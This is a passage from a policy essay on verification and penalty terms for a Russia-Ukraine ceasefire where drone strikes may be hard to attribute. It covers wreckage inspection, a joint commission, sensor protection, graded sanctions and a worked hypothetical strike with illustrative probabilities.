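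But negotiators should not copy the whole definition. According to the chair, it covers a weapon that picks its own targets from a general class. The definition treats an attack differently when people have chosen a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation. Russia could argue that the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, which its crews had chosen, was such a group, even though a computer picked the exact target.

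### Wreckage and explanations

After a strike, both sides need to see the same evidence. The terms could require the side that was hit to seal the site until monitors and officers from both sides arrive, then copy any surviving memory chip in their presence. The 1996 protocol on mines requires new mines to carry their country of origin, month and year of production, and a serial or lot number. If a truce applied that rule to drones, launching an unmarked drone would be a violation.

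Civil aviation has the best record of shared investigation. Under its international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes investigates, but the countries that built and operated the aircraft may send representatives. In January 2020, Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board, and denied it for three days before admitting it. French experts read the flight recorders in July with investigators from other countries present. The process eventually worked between governments that distrusted each other, but Iran kept the recorders for six months, and a truce might collapse during such a long wait.

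A joint commission would therefore need a deadline for explaining strikes. Kemp proposes a commission in which Russian and Ukrainian officers exchange information and hold each other to account, perhaps with help from a team from other countries. It could require an explanation within 72 hours that named the unit, included the weapon's records and described what commanders had done to prevent another strike. If no explanation arrived, the commission would treat the strike as a violation. A guilty party could still lie, but it would have to give details that investigators could check, and it could no longer wait for attention to fade.

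Russian and Ukrainian officials have worked together in this way during the war. Under the Black Sea grain deal of July 2022, they worked alongside Turkish and UN officials at a centre in Istanbul, and joint teams inspected the ships. About 33 million tonnes of food left Ukrainian ports under the deal. It gave both governments something they wanted at first, but Russia withdrew after a year because it decided that it was no longer benefiting.

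Evidence also depends on the monitors' equipment surviving. Charap and colleagues recommend that a ceasefire treat interference with sensors as a violation and set consequences for it. In 1972, the Soviet Union and the United States similarly agreed not to interfere with the satellites and other means that each used to verify their missile treaties. Both largely kept the agreement, but each needed its own satellites and could have attacked the other's in return. A ceasefire mission has no means of retaliating.

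The terms could make each side responsible for the monitoring equipment on its own territory, so that monitors would not have to prove who cut a cable. An army could still jam a camera and say it was trying to jam an enemy drone. To discourage this, the terms could require notice of any jamming near a sensor, and could count an unannounced sensor failure against the side responsible for the sensor if a strike followed within hours.

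### Penalties that fit the violation

A threat to end a truce over one drone is rarely believable. A graded response starts with something small, such as compensation or a temporary ban on flights in the area, and becomes harsher as violations accumulate. The July 2020 package in Ukraine partly followed this design, since it required commanders to try a coordination mechanism before returning fire.

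The threshold for severe penalties matters a great deal. Suppose again that an honest party's weapons go astray on 2% of days, while a cheater attacks on 10% of days and blames a machine each time. The table shows how often each would reach a given limit in 60 days.

| Limit in 60 days | Honest party reaches it | Cheater reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Three strikes | 12% | 95% |
| Five strikes | 0.7% | 73% |

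A limit of three catches nearly every cheater but also punishes about one honest party in eight. A limit of five almost never punishes an honest party. A careful cheater could stay just below either limit, but only by giving up some of its attacks, and the smaller penalties would still apply to the rest.

Automatic penalties reduce the risk that outside governments will choose to ignore violations. In the earlier example, a violator faced consequences only 22% of the time because the victim acted on 30% of the cases it solved. If automatic rules raised that share to 90%, the violator would face consequences 65% of the time. Automatic rules would also make mistakes more harmful, because nobody could quietly overlook a wrong finding.

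The nuclear deal with Iran is the best-known example of automatic sanctions. Any remaining party to the deal could start a process that restored UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could use its veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China rejected the result as invalid, and the process could not make every country enforce the sanctions.

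Russia and Ukraine entered December 2026 without a general ceasefire, so no monitoring mission or automatic sanctions were in force between them. Ukraine and its allies had proposed terms about a year earlier, in two documents that did not bind Russia. A 20-point plan that President Zelensky published in December 2025, after talks with the United States, proposed monitoring the line of contact from space and with uncrewed systems, and restoring all sanctions if Russia invaded again. At a meeting in Paris in January 2026, Ukraine's allies backed American-led monitoring, with a special commission to attribute breaches and decide on remedies.

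A sanctions clause that applies only to an invasion does not cover smaller attacks. A drone strike on one substation would not trigger it, and neither would 20 such strikes over a winter. The commission described in Paris could respond to these attacks if it had a list of smaller penalties and the power to impose them. Even under the broader automatic sanctions that Shapiro and colleagues propose, somebody would have to decide which violations were serious enough to trigger them.

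### One night strike, step by step

An imagined incident shows how the terms would work together. On the twentieth night of a truce between two armies, A and B, an unmarked drone hits a substation on B's side, 25 km from the line, and kills a worker. A monitoring camera on A's side had gone offline 45 minutes earlier. A radar on a balloon detected the drone over A's territory, 10 km from the line, and tracked it for 20 minutes to the substation.

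| Time after the strike | What happens under the terms | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Duty officers talk on a hotline. A says it ordered nothing, and B holds its fire. | B's leaders retaliate at once, especially if many people have died. |
| 12 hours | Monitors and officers from both sides examine the wreck. They find a commercial computer, no antenna and no serial number. | B's soldiers remove or plant parts before the others arrive. |
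| 24 hours | Monitors visit the suspected launch area and find only tyre tracks. | A delays access until the tracks have gone. |
| 72 hours | A blames a local unit that released a stored drone without orders, and hands over the unit's records. | A invents the story and alters the records. |
| 5 days | The commission publishes its finding. | A's officers refuse to agree to it. |
| 7 days | A pays for repairs and grounds its drones in that sector for two weeks. | A refuses, and outside governments do nothing. |

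The commission can be more confident about where the drone came from than about who ordered the strike. Suppose that before seeing the drone's track, it put the chance that A's commanders ordered the strike at 25%, the chance of a fault or a disobedient unit on A's side at 45%, and the chance that somebody else was responsible at 30%. Suppose also that such a track would appear in 90% of strikes from A's side and 10% of others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the drone came from A's side rises to 95%, but the chance that A's commanders ordered the strike rises only to 34%.

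The dark camera makes it more likely that A's commanders ordered the strike. If they would disable a camera before half of the strikes they order, and a camera would fail for any other reason before one in ten of the rest, the chance that they ordered this one rises to 72%. That is still too uncertain to accuse a government of lying. The commission can instead find that a drone entered forbidden airspace from A's territory, that it had no serial number and that A failed to protect a sensor. Each finding carries a modest penalty, whatever A's commanders intended.

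This approach would be unfair to a weak government. If the crew belonged to an armed group that A could not control, A would be penalized for an attack it had tried to prevent, and the group would have a new way to hurt A. The commission could reduce the penalty if A showed that it had searched for the crew and made arrests. But A would have an incentive to arrest the wrong people, and a commission split evenly between the two armies might never agree on whether A had done enough. A neutral chair with a casting vote would help, as long as both governments accepted the chair.

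The process also depends on B's patience. Although five days is quick for an investigation, it is a long wait for a government whose citizens have just died. In the meantime, B could take steps that don't break the truce, such as moving air defences closer to the substation.

### Who would accept these terms

A strong objection from people who think politics decides whether a truce lasts is that governments willing to share their maps, open their launch sites and accept automatic penalties are probably the ones that already want peace. Those most likely to cheat will refuse the terms or sign a vague version. The selection problem in research on past ceasefires supports this objection, as does Russia's refusal at the 2026 conference to accept even the word "negotiate".

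The objection applies better to wreckage rules than to last-launch times, timers and maps. A government that plans to attack gains nothing from honest wreckage rules and will try to weaken them. But the other terms mainly prevent attacks that neither side wants, so governments that sincerely want a truce need them too, as the United States did in Leys's scenario.

Negotiators can also put first the terms that help show whether a government will comply. If it refuses to declare its waiting weapons, or keeps launching drones after the agreed deadline, the other side learns this before the truce begins and before pulling back any troops. A government could meet these early terms and still cheat a year later if its aims or leaders change. Charap and colleagues suggest scheduling reviews and automatically reopening the terms after repeated violations. The parties to the Minsk agreements had no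 such procedure and kept up the formalities for years after the deadlines had passed.
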